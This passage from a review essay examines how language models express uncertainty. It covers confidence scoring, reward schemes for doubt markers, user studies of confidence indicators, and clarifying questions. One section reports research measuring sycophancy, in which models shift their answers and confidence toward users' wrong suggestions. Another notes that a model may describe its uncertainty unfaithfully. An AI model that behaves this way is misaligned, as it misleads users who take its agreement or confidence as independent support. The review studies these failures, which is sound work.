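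In the usual sense of "epistemic", a wrong answer to a question with one right answer is an epistemic error, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, whatever confidence the model states. Suppose the bishop came from Dijon. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "Lyon" with 90% confidence makes an epistemic error and one that gives the same answer with 40% confidence makes an aleatoric error, though the same reference book would correct both. The figures show that the model became much less confident when it was wrong, which is an improvement, but they do not show that 65% of its remaining errors came from randomness. Guo and colleagues also use low confidence as a reason to search for documents, which would be pointless if the doubt were aleatoric in the usual sense.

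Their second method has the model write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it reaches a step it is unsure of. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns 0 with it. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $7q-2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it, so including the marker is better when $q$ is below about 57%.

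After this training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most of that gain may come from better formatting, because the share of responses that ended with a properly labelled answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If the unlabelled responses counted as wrong, accuracy among the labelled ones was about 30% before training and 29% after.

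An uncertainty marker beside one step could help a reader more than a confidence number at the end, because it shows which fact to check. Guo and colleagues tested the marker as a trigger for automatic searches, not with people.

### Confidence that follows the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) measured it by adding a suggested answer to the prompt, sometimes with a statement that the user was about 20% or 80% sure. One task was to predict how a conversation would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. When the suggestions were always wrong and didn't state how sure the user was, accuracy on this task fell by 21 percentage points for Qwen2 72B and by 45 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When such suggestions were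 always right, accuracy rose by 18 and 31 points, respectively.

Following a user's suggestion can be reasonable. If a model is evenly split between Canberra and Sydney, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests Canberra, the model's confidence in Canberra should rise to 80%. Sycophancy is a problem when the model shifts further than the user's reliability justifies. Even a justified shift can mislead a user who takes the model's 80% as independent support, since the increase came entirely from the user's own suggestion.

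Uncertainty estimates held up better than accuracy. On the conversation task, the Brier score of the models' stated confidence, after Platt scaling, improved by 0.08 when all the suggestions were wrong and by 0.12 when all were right. These improvements are less reassuring because Sicilia and colleagues refitted the scaling for each mixture of right and wrong suggestions. If bad suggestions reduce accuracy to 10%, a constant estimate of 10% has a Brier score of only 0.09, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

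They therefore also report how much of the variation in correctness an estimate explains. On factual and reasoning questions where any suggestion from the user was correct, ordinary Platt scaling of token probabilities explained 2%. Adding whether the user had made a suggestion, and how sure the user claimed to be, raised this to 13%. A chatbot's confidence is therefore easier to interpret when the calculation includes the user's confidence, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

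### What people infer from the text

Most users see a model's words and not its probabilities. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people each read 40 questions with only a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance.

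People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right, perhaps less than people expected from everyday use. This would not explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, explanations of varying length stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The wording strongly affected people's estimates. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

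To simulate a model that reports its doubt accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's probability. The remaining estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who have no better answer and no source to check gain little from knowing that an answer is doubtful.

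Other research has reached similar conclusions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes a finding that hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept the answers, but no more accurate. Refusals do not seem to help people judge the remaining answers either. A system that withholds its most doubtful answers should be more reliable when it does answer, but participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) did not perceive the definite answers of systems that sometimes refused as more confident.

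### One indicator, several readings

People disagree about what a number beside the answer means, even though it looks clearer than a phrase. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. These differences matter because someone who thinks the system has checked its answer has less reason to check it themselves.

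In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for other information online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

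Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving either a right or a wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw no indicator, and others saw source icons, a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with a remark expressing high or low confidence.

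People rated answers 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. This is a very small difference, given that the confidence shown dropped from 85% to 30%. Indicators also had small effects on trust, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Correctness then had by far the largest effect, with trust rising by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and falling by 1.42 if it was wrong.

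The effect unsurprisingly disappeared once the result was known, because a forecast adds little by then. The small effect beforehand is more worrying for designers. But the experiment could not show whether a good indicator helps. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so paying attention to the indicator would not have made anyone's judgement more accurate. The experiment measured how strongly people react to an indicator, and did not test different kinds of doubt.

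One version, which combined source icons with a remark, came close to telling people what would settle the question. Its low-confidence remark about the snake plant suggested checking a favourite gardening resource. This version got the highest rating for giving enough information to judge the answer, 3.50 compared with 3.34 for a confidence label in a speech bubble.

### Asking questions and explaining the doubt

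Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a chatbot should deal with uncertainty through conversation, by asking the user for missing information and then explaining any doubt that remains.

A user may leave out a detail or even the task. Someone who pastes in a paragraph without instructions might want a summary, a translation or a correction. If $t$ is the task, the probability of a reply $y$ to the message $x$ is

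$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(y\mid t)$$

If the model assigns equal probability to the three tasks and has no uncertainty about what it would write for each, its total uncertainty is still $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which only the user can remove.

The chatbot could choose a question by estimating how much uncertainty each one would remove, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose. Suppose a user who asks for a film's release date is equally likely to mean either of two countries, and 90% likely to mean the general release rather than the premiere. If all four dates are different, asking which country removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking which release removes only 0.47 bits. The chatbot should ask about the country first, and might reasonably assume the general release.

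Questions also take up the user's time. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a chatbot that asks too many may lose the user's interest. But one that asks none has to give a vague or very long answer, or make assumptions without mentioning them. They accept that learning when to ask from records of past conversations would mostly work for standard exchanges such as customer service. But a model that imitates such records may ask for something the user has already told it. They cite a test in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognized ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is old, and current ones may well do better.

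When some doubt remains, Kirchhof and colleagues want the reply to state which answers are possible, why the model is unsure between them, and what would help decide. For the bishop, it might explain that Lyon is more likely than Dijon, that two chronicles disagree, and that the diocese's records could settle the matter. This is much more informative than "60%", and people may trust a high number blindly. Kirchhof and colleagues prefer numbers when the output goes to another program, such as one that withholds answers below a confidence threshold.

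The explanation must also be faithful to the model's actual uncertainty. A model might mention Dijon only because similar texts do, even though its sampled answers always name Lyon. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore call for tests of whether a list of possibilities is as short as it can be while still covering every answer the model is likely to give.

### Whether knowing the kind of doubt helps

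*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents CLUE, a method that finds where documents agree or conflict with a claim and has the model explain how this affects its certainty. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones from a prompt that did not point out the conflicts.

An explanation that people like may still not improve their decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people, who each assessed eight claims. For each claim, an AI system gave a true-or-false verdict, a certainty percentage, and two documents that participants could open. One group also got CLUE's explanation of the uncertainty, a second got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

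| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Difference, in points | 39.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |

People who read about the uncertainty used wrong verdicts slightly less often, but they also used right ones less often. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Warren and colleagues planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

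The documents may have made up for the missing explanations. In the group shown only a percentage, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups, so they could find any conflicts themselves. The explanations also varied in quality. For a claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as its construction used, one explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said this, then used part of the same headline as support for the claim. One participant called some of the AI's output contradictory and confusing. The result is therefore weak evidence against giving people good explanations of uncertainty.

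This study comes closest to testing whether the kind of doubt matters, but it compared explanations of conflicting evidence about claims that were each either true or false. None of the studies told some people that the doubt came from the model and others that it came from the world, and then measured whether they made better decisions. People do distinguish the two kinds of doubt in ordinary language, and a confidence level alone often fails to improve their decisions, but the benefit of telling them which kind a model has is still only a proposal.

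A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether it helps to tell people which kind of doubt an answer involves. Participants would see answers with the same stated confidence, some about facts they could look up and some about random outcomes, and the wording of the questions would not make the difference obvious. They could pay a small fee to search for more information, and half of them would see a label giving the kind of doubt. If the labels helped, this half would search more often for the facts and less often for the random outcomes than the other half, and would have more points left after fees. Another group should get labels from an actual uncertainty estimate, including its mistakes, because someone who is wrongly told that nobody can know the answer will probably stop looking for it.
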